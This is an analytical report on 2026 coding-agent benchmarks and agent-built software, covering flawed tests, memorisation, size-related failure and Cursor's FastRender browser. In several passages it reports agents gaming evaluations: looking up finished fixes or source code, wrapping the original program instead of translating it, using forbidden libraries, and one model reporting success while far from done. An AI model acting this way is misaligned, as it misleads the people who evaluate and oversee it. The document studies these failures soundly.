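| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% |

The older models did far worse on the longer tasks than on the short ones, while the newest did almost as well on both. If the benchmark were sound, this would be good evidence that better models can have success rates that fall less as tasks get longer, at least for tasks of up to four hours.

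OpenAI had already abandoned SWE-bench Verified by then. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

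OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 could reproduce the exact human fix for one task from a snippet of the task's description. Gemini 3 Flash did the same for another task when given only its identification number.

The two problems together cast doubt on the 97% score. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered the answers. Memory would also help most on the longest tasks, because recalling a fix takes no longer when the bug is hard. The flat success rates of the newest models are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

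OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and requires larger changes, averaging 300 lines. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete work.

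Agents have also found ways to cheat on SWE-Bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that an agent with a command line could look up the finished fix in the project's history or download it. CAIS blocked both routes before running its tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

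### Writing tests

A coding agent that checks its own work with weak tests catches and fixes a smaller share of its mistakes (*d* in the earlier formula *e*(1 − *d*)).

Researchers often measure a set of tests by its coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking whether the line did the right thing. In mutation testing, which is more demanding, researchers make many copies of the program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and count how many of these "mutants" fail at least one test.

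Models do well by this measure on small programs. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten configurations of recent models write tests for 100 Python classes, which are small bundles of related functions. The models' tests caught between 90% and 96% of the mutants, compared with 88% for tests written by people. However, these scores count only the test suites that ran, which covered different classes for people and for models, and the human suites ran more reliably.

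*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used more complex code. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 Java functions chosen from the most complex 5% of a large collection. About a fifth of the tests did not run successfully. The rest mostly covered ordinary use. They almost always included both values of a true-or-false input, but included a missing value in only 35% of the cases where one was possible, and a negative number in only 24%. They scored lowest, 0.10 out of 1, on checking the code that handles errors.

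The same gaps appeared in a comparison group of 700 simple functions, though they were smaller, so complexity makes the tests worse but is not the only cause. Shi and colleagues point out that people also tend to test the expected case and forget the unusual ones. For an agent, *d* may fall as the code becomes more complex, so that more mistakes remain in the programs where it makes more of them.

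Tests also have to remain useful when the program changes. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, altered programs and had models write new tests for them. Only 66% of the new tests passed when the alteration changed what the program did, compared with 79% when it changed only the wording of the code. Rewording should not affect a model that understands the program, so Haroon and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on how code looks.

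A passing test can also do harm, because a model that writes tests by reading the existing code may mistake a bug for the intended behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests generated for real changes to software projects and found that such tests can preserve bugs and hinder their correction, since they fail when somebody fixes the bug. Mutation testing does not reveal this problem because it measures whether tests detect changes to the present code, and a test that expects the buggy behaviour detects them very well.

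### What maintainers would accept

The people who maintain an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the official version. They want code that works and that they can read and maintain later.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 human changes that the projects had merged, without being told who had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others for breaking other code or failing to fix the original problem.

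The changes in this study were tiny, with human versions averaging about 17 lines. Stricter grading can therefore halve a success rate even when the changes are no larger. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that time horizons fell from about 50 minutes under automatic grading to about eight minutes under the maintainers' standard.

METR does not think the result shows a fixed limit. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

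Senior SWE-Bench allows a similar comparison with newer models. It comes from Snorkel, which sells data for training and testing AI. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks. The figure fell to 34.7% when the change also had to meet a quality standard, such as following the project's conventions and avoiding needless code. Two language models judged the quality, which is less convincing than a maintainer's decision, although Snorkel checked an earlier version of the judging against human experts.

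Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 33 of the 95 tasks (34.7%). Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, but 55 were solved by at least one. Many of the failures were therefore on tasks that another model with the same score solved.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write the grading rules for its FrontierCode benchmark. For the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. Some of their criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest are scored on quality.

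One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines by the old method. The user would see the same text either way, so the solution would have passed ordinary tests. But if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

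Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder. Compared with version 1.1, the human solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files, there are 43% more blockers, and more of the criteria concern things the agent has to work out for itself, such as whether the same bug exists elsewhere in the code. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

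The extra blockers could account for much of this. If the scores were simple pass rates and each blocker were an independent chance to fail, then by the compounding formula, 43% more blockers would lower Claude Opus 5.5's score from 54.6% to about 42%, a larger drop than it actually had. Kimi K3's score would fall only to about 31%, so the larger changes or the missing instructions probably lowered its score too. The calculation is rough, because the scores include marks for quality and the blockers on a task are unlikely to be independent.

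All the scores come from Cognition. Epoch AI marks the previous version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Companies that sell coding tools or data have some commercial reason to publish tests that current models fail, though the maintainers' involvement makes FrontierCode's standards more credible.

### Private company code

Every benchmark described so far uses open-source projects, whose code is probably in the models' training data. Real-SWE uses private code that its developer, Specific Labs, licensed from businesses. In one task, an agent has to repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the service set their own tax rate, some get the rate from an outside provider, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The instructions describe what the businesses need, but the agent has to find out how the code works.

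Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best of eight agents, Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 96% on SWE-bench Verified, succeeded in 16.2%. These results do not establish that models depend on having seen the code before, because the benchmark has only ten tasks, the tasks are more complicated than most in SWE-bench Verified, and nobody has published a version with familiar code for comparison. Each agent attempted every task eight times, which measures its consistency on those tasks well but gives little evidence of how it would do on other company code.

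### Large changes to large systems

LoLBench, the benchmark in which Peng and colleagues compared the sizes of solutions, has by far the largest changes. Its 100 tasks come from 29 systems, including the Python language and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code. For each task, the agent receives a proposal of about 5,000 words that a person wrote to persuade the project to adopt a new feature. One proposal was to replace the part of Python that reads programmers' code. The proposals explain what the feature should do and its general design, but seldom say which parts of the system to change. The human solutions change an average of about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

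Peng and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and harness. The best two both used Claude Opus 5 and completed 14% of the tasks, while the average was 3.4%. With the Claude Code harness, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour, so it often built much of a feature without finishing it.

The agents' most common problem was finding all the code that needed to change. Depending on the agent, they edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the human programmers had edited. A good solution may not need to edit the same files, but the agents failed many tests, which suggests that they often missed necessary changes.

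Peng and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the difficulty came from the lack of detail. They gave three agents the same tasks along with a list of files and a description of the functions and classes that other code would use, both taken from the human solution.

| Agent | Proposal only | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
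| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

All three improved greatly, although the size of the change was the same. Some of the improvement may come from how the tests work rather than from better understanding. If a proposal does not specify a name and a test expects the one that the human programmers chose, a correct solution can fail until the agent is told the name. The benchmark reduces this risk by testing only through public interfaces, but names can differ there too. The additions also settled design decisions that are part of the work and that the agent would otherwise have had to make.

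### How much of the drop comes from size

Kimi K3 is useful for comparing the benchmarks because it has taken all five.

| Benchmark | Main differences from SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K3 | Best model in the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | None | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Judgement of quality | 20.2% | 34.7% |
| Real-SWE | Private code, brief instructions | 18.8% | 38.8% |
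| FrontierCode 2.0 | Maintainers' criteria, incomplete instructions | 17.7% | 45.5% |
| LoLBench | Very large changes, general proposals | 5.0% | 14.0% |

Grading accounts for much of the low scores in the middle of the table. Claude Opus 5 lost nearly half its successes on Senior SWE-Bench when its work was judged on quality as well as behaviour, and maintainers rejected a similar share of older models' work on very small changes.

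LoLBench does not judge quality, so that cannot explain its low scores. Unfamiliar code probably does not explain them either, because the systems are famous and the human solutions are public. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on LoLBench in the same simple harness, a difference of 83 percentage points. Adding the files and interfaces to the instructions recovered 20 points in the Claude Code harness, where it had also started at 14%. That leaves 63 points for the size of the change, the size of the system and whatever else makes these features hard to build. Together, these factors seem to matter more than vague instructions, though they and vague instructions may also make each other worse.

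The fall is close to what simple compounding would predict. If every changed line carried the same risk, an agent that succeeded on 97% of 38-line changes would succeed on about 11% of 2,800-line changes and about 1% of 5,500-line changes. Half of the human solutions in LoLBench are shorter than about 2,800 lines, so Claude Opus 5's 14% is not surprising. With the extra guidance it succeeded on 34%, well above the prediction for a change of typical size. The 14% may match the prediction partly by luck, because remembered answers may have inflated the 97%, and LoLBench's tasks differ from bug fixes in more than size.

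None of these benchmarks measures whether people's success would fall more slowly than the models'. The projects' own programmers completed every feature in LoLBench, but the benchmark includes only proposals that somebody finished. Those programmers also knew the systems and could discuss the design with colleagues, while each agent had one attempt and at most six hours.

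## Benchmarks in which models must build a whole program

An agent that writes a program from scratch doesn't have to understand other people's code, as it would when changing a large system, but it has to make all the design decisions itself. In several benchmarks from 2026, an agent must reproduce what an existing program does. The original, called the reference program, determines the correct output, and its length roughly indicates the size of the task.

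### Translating a program into another language

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on translating 21 open-source programs from one programming language to another, such as from C to Go. The agents could read all the original code and had four hours for each program. Hidden tests then compared each translation's behaviour with the original's, regardless of how the agent had organised the code. The four agents used either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, both about a year old.

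The average test pass rate was 91.3% for programs of under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for medium-sized programs and 15.3% for programs of 50,000 lines or more. The 91.3% is weak evidence because it comes from only three programs, which had 14 lines, 762 lines and about 2,500 lines. The agents passed almost every test on these programs, except in one translation that scored zero.

The other 18 programs are more informative. The table divides the large programs into two groups and shows the highest score any agent got on each program.

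| Length of the original | Programs | Average test pass rate | Average for the best agent on each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91% | 100% |
| 10,000 to 22,400 lines | 6 | 67% | 98% |
| 50,000 to 62,000 lines | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 117,000 to 211,000 lines | 8 | 13% | 27% |

Agents score much lower on programs of 50,000 lines or more than on programs of 22,400 lines or fewer, and the benchmark has no programs in between. Above 50,000 lines, length makes little further difference. The best agents did no worse on the longest programs than on those of 50,000 to 62,000 lines, though the longest are about three times the length.

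The full-solve rate can fall as programs get larger even if the test pass rate doesn't. If each command works 90% of the time, whatever the program's size, the test pass rate stays near 90%, but the chance that every command works falls from 59% with five commands to 1.5% with forty. In the larger translations, however, the individual parts worked much less often, and this compounding doesn't explain that.

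This is partly because the agents did not write most of the programs' parts. They were allowed four hours, but their runs averaged between 16 and 39 minutes, depending on the agent. Codex wrote 1,059 lines to translate Hugo, a 122,000-line program that generates websites, and 773 lines to translate a 162,000-line code formatter. For a task manager with more than 52 commands, the agents typically wrote 10 to 12. Li and colleagues infer that agents cannot plan well enough to judge the whole job before they start. The models' training or instructions may also lead them to hand in work after a modest effort. Either way, the 15.3% reflects what the agents did in about half an hour, and they might have achieved more by carrying on.

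More time would not have solved every problem. The largest program, a calculator called Qalculate, needs a system for symbolic mathematics, and no agent wrote more than basic arithmetic. Another program formats code by detailed rules that differ between languages. The long programs in this benchmark are also more specialised than the short ones, so the results cannot separate the effects of length and subject matter.

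Failures on the medium-sized programs look more like accidents. For each of the six, at least one agent passed 94% or more of the tests. An off-by-one error made one translation of a tool that counts lines of code fail 96% of its tests. A single syntax error stopped another translation from loading, so it passed only 0.5% of its tests, while a different agent's translation passed 99.5%. Each agent attempted each program only once, so it is unknown how often the agents that failed would have succeeded on a second attempt.

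The rules also had a large effect on the scores. In a trial with ten programs and no ban on shortcuts, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests but translated only three of the programs. For two of the others it relied on existing code, and for five it wrote a thin wrapper that ran the original program, which tests of behaviour alone cannot distinguish from a translation.

### Command-line tools that do not follow the pattern

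Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no steady decline in scores with program size on the CLI-Tool-Bench benchmark. They had agents write 94 command-line tools from a description, the tool's help text and one working example of each kind of command. The agents had neither the original program nor the tests. For each command, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of tests in which the new tool changed the same files as the original and printed output that GPT-5.4 judged to have the same meaning. They then averaged these shares across each tool's commands.

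Across seven models and two harnesses, the average score was 32.7% for tools of up to 1,500 lines, 25.1% for those of 1,500 to 4,000 lines, and 28.9% for longer ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that scores rise again for the longest tools because large projects have better documentation. The introductory documents of the longest tools were nearly three times as long as those of the shortest, so agents had a fuller specification. They did not test this explanation by giving agents shorter documents for the same tools. The rise is also only 3.8 percentage points and is based on 21 medium-sized tools and 33 long ones, so it may be due to chance.

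Even without the recovery, the scores barely depend on size. Some failures, such as the 23.3% of runs in which the finished tool could not be installed, had little to do with how much the tool had to do. The score is also an average over commands, so a tool with forty commands can score 30% as easily as a tool with four. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that each part of a program gets worse as the program grows, at least for tools like the longest ones here, which average about 18,500 lines. It does not show that agents finish long tools as often as short ones, since a long tool usually has more commands, all of which must work.

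### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write a replacement for a program without reading its code. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, and may write the replacement in any language. The 200 programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of 8,635, and include the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite.

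Yang and colleagues used another agent to write the hidden tests. This agent could read the original code, and it kept adding tests to reach parts of the program that the existing tests missed. The researchers discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time. The median program has 770 tests.

When the benchmark was published in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully solved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

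With this many tests, a model can do quite good work and still have a full-solve rate of zero. If a replacement had an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it would pass all of them only 0.04% of the time. It would need a 99.91% chance on each test to pass them all half the time. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows how strict the standard is. Test pass rates, by contrast, can overstate how much of a program works. This is partly why *NL2Repo-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of libraries with a median length of 74,000 lines, sets out each feature separately.

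Test pass rates on ProgramBench fall as programs get larger. Yang and colleagues gave each program a difficulty score, log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + dependencies) − 2. Dependencies are outside packages the program needs to run. A tenfold increase in length adds one point. They called programs scoring below 2 easy and those scoring 4 or more hard.

| Model | Easy (28 programs) | Medium (143) | Hard (29) |
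|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 52.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 48.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 50.9% | 39.9% | 18.0% |
| GPT 5 mini | 21.3% | 15.9% | 11.0% |

All nine models follow this pattern, which is good evidence that agents do worse on larger programs under these conditions. The better models did not lose a smaller share of their score. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about a third as much on the hard programs as on the easy ones, while GPT 5 mini scored about half as much. This may be because a weak model earns most of its score from simple tests that even a rough version of the program passes, and programs of every size have some simple tests.

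The job is smaller than the length of the original program suggests, however. Replacements that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Agents often write shorter programs by using a more compact language, such as Python instead of C.

People did not attempt these tasks, so the benchmark can't show whether their success would fall more slowly than models' as complexity rises. Yang and colleagues guess that a person or team would need days, weeks or months to rebuild an average program. The median original had 22 contributors and was nearly eight years old, so its development is hardly comparable with one agent working for at most six hours.

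### Why the MirrorCode results are so much better

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is a benchmark of 25 programs that has much the same task as ProgramBench. An agent must rebuild a program without seeing its code, and the replacement's output must match the original's exactly. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. The failed test involved a rarely used command for changing dates. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

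The same model solved none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, most of which are shorter than gotree. Scoring explains part of the contrast, because gotree's one failed test would keep it from counting as solved in ProgramBench too. But Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on only about six ProgramBench programs, so scoring cannot explain the whole difference.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
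|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, chosen largely automatically | 25, chosen as feasible for a person |
| Tests available during the work | None | Some, with others held out |
| Limit for each attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 7 days and 10 billion tokens on the current leaderboard |
| Cost with Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.81 on average | $251 for gotree |

Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench program. Epoch AI has allowed far more in other cases, including an attempt that ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. But a bigger budget by itself would probably not have changed the ProgramBench results much, because the agents ended 98.1% of the runs themselves, usually long before they reached a limit.

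Visible tests may explain why the MirrorCode agents kept working. An agent that can run a set of tests sees which commands still give the wrong output, so it has a clear reason to continue. In ProgramBench, an agent can run the original program and compare the results, but it has to think of every comparison itself, so it may never test an option it forgot to implement. In the earlier formula *e*(1 − *d*), visible tests raise *d*, and they help most with omissions, which both agents and people are bad at noticing.

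The choice of programs probably matters too. Yang and colleagues require an agent to reproduce any repeatable behaviour of the original, however odd. They checked that no test used an undocumented option, but an agent still has to discover how each option handles unusual input. They say the first MirrorCode programs were selected by hand because a person could plausibly rebuild them, and that their documentation was closer to a full specification.

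Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the contrast. Both benchmarks use open-source programs, whose code the models have probably seen in training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation was not the main cause of success, though it may have contributed.

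Yang and colleagues also tested for memory by making models use a different language from the original program's. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, as one would expect if they had been recalling code. But all three GPT models improved, perhaps because the rule led them to use a language that suited them better. In presenting *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new programs, Vetto argues that a model may have seen a program's code and still be unable to recall it from the program's behaviour alone.

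Cheating was a more obvious danger than memorization. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, a panel of nine AI judges decided that three of them had cheated on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code. The main ProgramBench results come from runs without internet access, and MirrorCode agents have no access either.

Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time for the same programs, so we don't know how much of the difference each one causes. The evidence suggests to me that visible tests and longer work matter most, since they reinforce each other.

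Gotree shows that a model can write a program of this size almost without error under favourable conditions, so the low scores elsewhere do not mean that models cannot handle programs this large.

### Products that grow one request at a time

People who build software with an agent rarely describe all of it at the start. They ask for a first version and then for one feature after another, so the agent has to keep building on its own code.

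The benchmark *ViBench* uses tasks drawn from this kind of work, covering new applications and added features. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, produced a fully correct result on the first try in 46% and 42% of cases. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a longer version that the software platform Replit uses to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products modelled on well-known software, responding to 241 requests in all, or about 14 per product. An agent with a web browser grades each product only after it is finished, using an average of 32 test plans per product (544 in all). The product passes only if every plan succeeds.

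The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. If each of a build's 32 plans had an independent 98% chance of success, all of them would succeed in about 52% of builds (0.98³²). The actual figure is higher, which suggests that failures tend to occur together in the same builds. For instance, one broken login page could make several plans fail. A 98% pass rate means an average of 0.64 failed plans per build. If those failures all fall in 35% of builds, the faulty builds average about 1.8 failed plans each, compared with 1.3 if failures were independent.

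The 98% and the 65% are each the highest figure among three models, and may come from different models. The conclusion holds either way, because the model that reached 65% passed at most 98% of the plans, and would have scored about 52% or less if its failures were independent. The number of builds matters more. If that model built each product only once, 65% would be 11 of the 17 products, compared with about nine if failures were independent. Chance could easily produce a difference of two.

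Such a strict standard also requires a very accurate grader. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of test plans would reject 28% of perfect products. The grader in the first ViBench agreed with human experts on 99% of individual steps, and Catasta reports that the new version has a validated procedure to keep the strict score reliable.

Success is much rarer when each request is larger. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 chains of 5 to 15 dependent requests, with each request involving several hours of engineering. The best model solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 were not solved by any model. An agent with about an 84% chance of success on each request would complete a ten-request chain 18.5% of the time, so the low score is compatible with fairly good work on single requests. However, early mistakes carry forward, and a poor design decision on the second request may make the ninth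 much harder.

Adding a feature can also break existing ones. *ProductWebBench* (2026) tests whether agents that modify a website preserve what already worked. In one set of runs, 10.8% broke something that had passed an earlier check. An agent that tests only the feature it has just added will miss these mistakes.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures how verbose code becomes and how much its structure erodes as agents extend it over repeated rounds, and finds that quality problems accumulate. Untidy code can still work, and people's programs often get untidier with repeated changes too, so this doesn't show that models are worse than people at maintaining a program. But if untidy code makes later changes more likely to go wrong, the per-step error rate will rise during a project, and the success rate will fall faster than the basic compounding formula predicts. ViBench 2.0 suggests that any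 such effect can be small over a dozen or so requests, since the strongest models' finished products still passed nearly all of their test plans.

### Stopping early, missing parts and single files

Early stopping is the most common complaint in these studies, but it does not seem to be a fixed trait of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 steps per program in ProgramBench and was among the three best models. When Hu and colleagues ran it in a similar simple harness, it averaged about seven steps and came last. It often submitted its work without checking that the code compiled, and only about half of the tools it built could be installed. It may have worked longer in ProgramBench because agents there could compare their program with an original, while those in the other study had only documents.

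How an agent uses its time, and what information the harness gives it, matter at least as much as how long it works. In one of Hu and colleagues' harnesses, MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 88 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 12 steps and scored 29%. Some agents used their extra steps to repeat the same failed repairs. On RepoMod-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored 30% in Codex and 43% in another harness, OpenCode, although its OpenCode runs were shorter.

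Missing functions are easy to overlook because the program still runs. In 6.7% of the runs that Hu and colleagues analysed, the finished tool reported no error but did not do what it was built to do; for example, one tool for deleting files did not delete any.

Agents also divide their programs into fewer parts than people do. The more successful replacements in ProgramBench had a median of 3 code files, compared with 15 in the originals, and far fewer functions. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file. Hu and colleagues also found that every model usually put a whole tool into one to three files. They suggest that this helps an agent keep the program in view and avoids errors in the links between files.

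A single file may be sensible for a program of 1,000 lines. None of these studies tested whether using a single file causes failures, and the ProgramBench comparison covers only replacements that already passed most of their tests. Problems are more likely to appear as the program grows, because code without clear divisions lets more parts affect each other. To measure the effect, researchers could have the same model build the same large program twice, once in its usual style and once with a modular design set in advance.

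## Case reports: web browsers and a C compiler written by agents

In 2026 several engineers had agents write web browsers and a C compiler, which are far larger than the programs in most benchmarks. They published the code, so other people could run it and look for problems.

A web browser reads a page's text and structure (HTML), applies rules for fonts, colours and positions (CSS), works out where every element goes, and draws the result. JavaScript programs in the page can change any of this while the page is on the screen. A compiler also works in several stages, translating the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In both kinds of program, a small mistake in one part can cause errors elsewhere. If a browser gets the width of one column wrong, everything beside it moves, and if a compiler mistranslates one operation, every program that uses the operation may go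 wrong without warning.

Browsers and compilers are also unusually well specified. Public standards describe what they should do, and large public test suites check whether they do it. The engineer Wilson Lin told Willison (2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that a browser is an extremely ambitious project but has a good specification, and that anyone can see how well it works by looking at the screen. An agent can also use an existing browser or compiler as a reference program. Several are open source, so their code is probably in the models' training data. These advantages make the job easier for an agent than its size suggests. A company's payroll system might be much smaller, but it has no public test suite.

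### How Cursor organised its agents

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, announced in January 2026 that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written a browser called FastRender in about a week. Wilson Lin, who led the project, started with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the plan and often reported success when it was far from finished. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more closely, and Lin's harness could soon build a simple browser without JavaScript support. A single agent would have taken far too long to build a complete browser, so Lin tried running many at once.

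At first the agents had equal roles and used a shared file to record what each was working on. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three. No agent was responsible for the difficult parts, and they mostly made small, safe changes.

Cursor then gave the agents separate roles, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without communicating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor later removed the judge after finding that the other agents were reasonably good at following their instructions to the end. In the final design, each worker sends its planner a written report, including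 any concerns, and the planner uses it to choose further tasks.

At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, with roughly 300 on each machine. They made about 1,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) an hour. Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not redirect it.

### How large FastRender was and what it could do

Published line counts for FastRender range from over one million to over three million. Lin's announcement gives more than a million lines in 1,000 files. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote of more than three million lines in thousands of files, according to Digital Today. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, gives a figure of about 1.6 million lines of Rust, the language the agents used. The code kept growing after the announcement, but Lin and Truell were describing the same week, so growth cannot explain the whole difference.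 The counts probably cover different things. For example, some may leave out the project's tests and its modified copies of outside libraries.

A higher line count would not make FastRender a greater achievement. Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, called it "incredibly bloated" in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He pointed to two other browser engines, Servo and Ladybird, which do much more with about a million lines each.

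Lin showed Willison pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow to appear. The agents had turned off JavaScript while they were still building support for it. In a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes running the browser himself. Google's front page looked mostly right, but its buttons had lost their styling and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison was impressed, and took the obvious faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine.

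But the agents had used existing libraries for some of the hard parts. Skia draws the graphics and HarfBuzz arranges the letters, and Willison considers both obvious choices. Taffy is harder to reconcile with Cursor's description of a browser built "from scratch", because it calculates two of the main kinds of page layout, and layout is central to a browser engine. The project also included QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. The agent that added it explained that it needed an engine to use while other agents were still writing the project's own. Lin blames the instructions, which had not listed the parts the agents had to write themselves. The instructions for a later run named the forbidden libraries, and Lin reports that this corrected the problem.

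### The build failures

Critics were more concerned about whether the code worked at all. Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes tried to compile FastRender and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The project's automated builds were failing too, and embedding-shapes went back through 100 commits without finding one that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not supplied build instructions or a version known to work. embedding-shapes concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled.

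According to Lin, Cursor had deliberately allowed broken commits, relying on other agents to fix small errors soon afterwards. When every commit had to be perfect, one typo could halt the whole system, because many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but accepts that a project run like this needs a final clean-up before release.

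This policy explains some of the evidence. At 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits cover only six minutes, so 100 broken commits in a row do not prove that FastRender had never compiled. The policy would also produce a high failure rate in automated builds. Digital Today cites The Register's report of an 88% task failure rate, which probably refers to those builds. But nobody had done the final clean-up before Cursor announced the result, and anyone who downloaded the browser that day got a program that would not run.

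Cursor fixed the build within days, but it is unclear whether agents or people did the work. In a forum discussion, embedding-shape noticed that the names and email addresses on the final commits kept changing, and suspected that people had patched the program by hand. Lin says that agents made "the vast majority" of the commits, so people may have made some of the repairs.

Cursor's staff made modest claims about the browser's quality. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Truell saying that it "kind of works" and a Cursor engineer who would not switch from Chrome to it.

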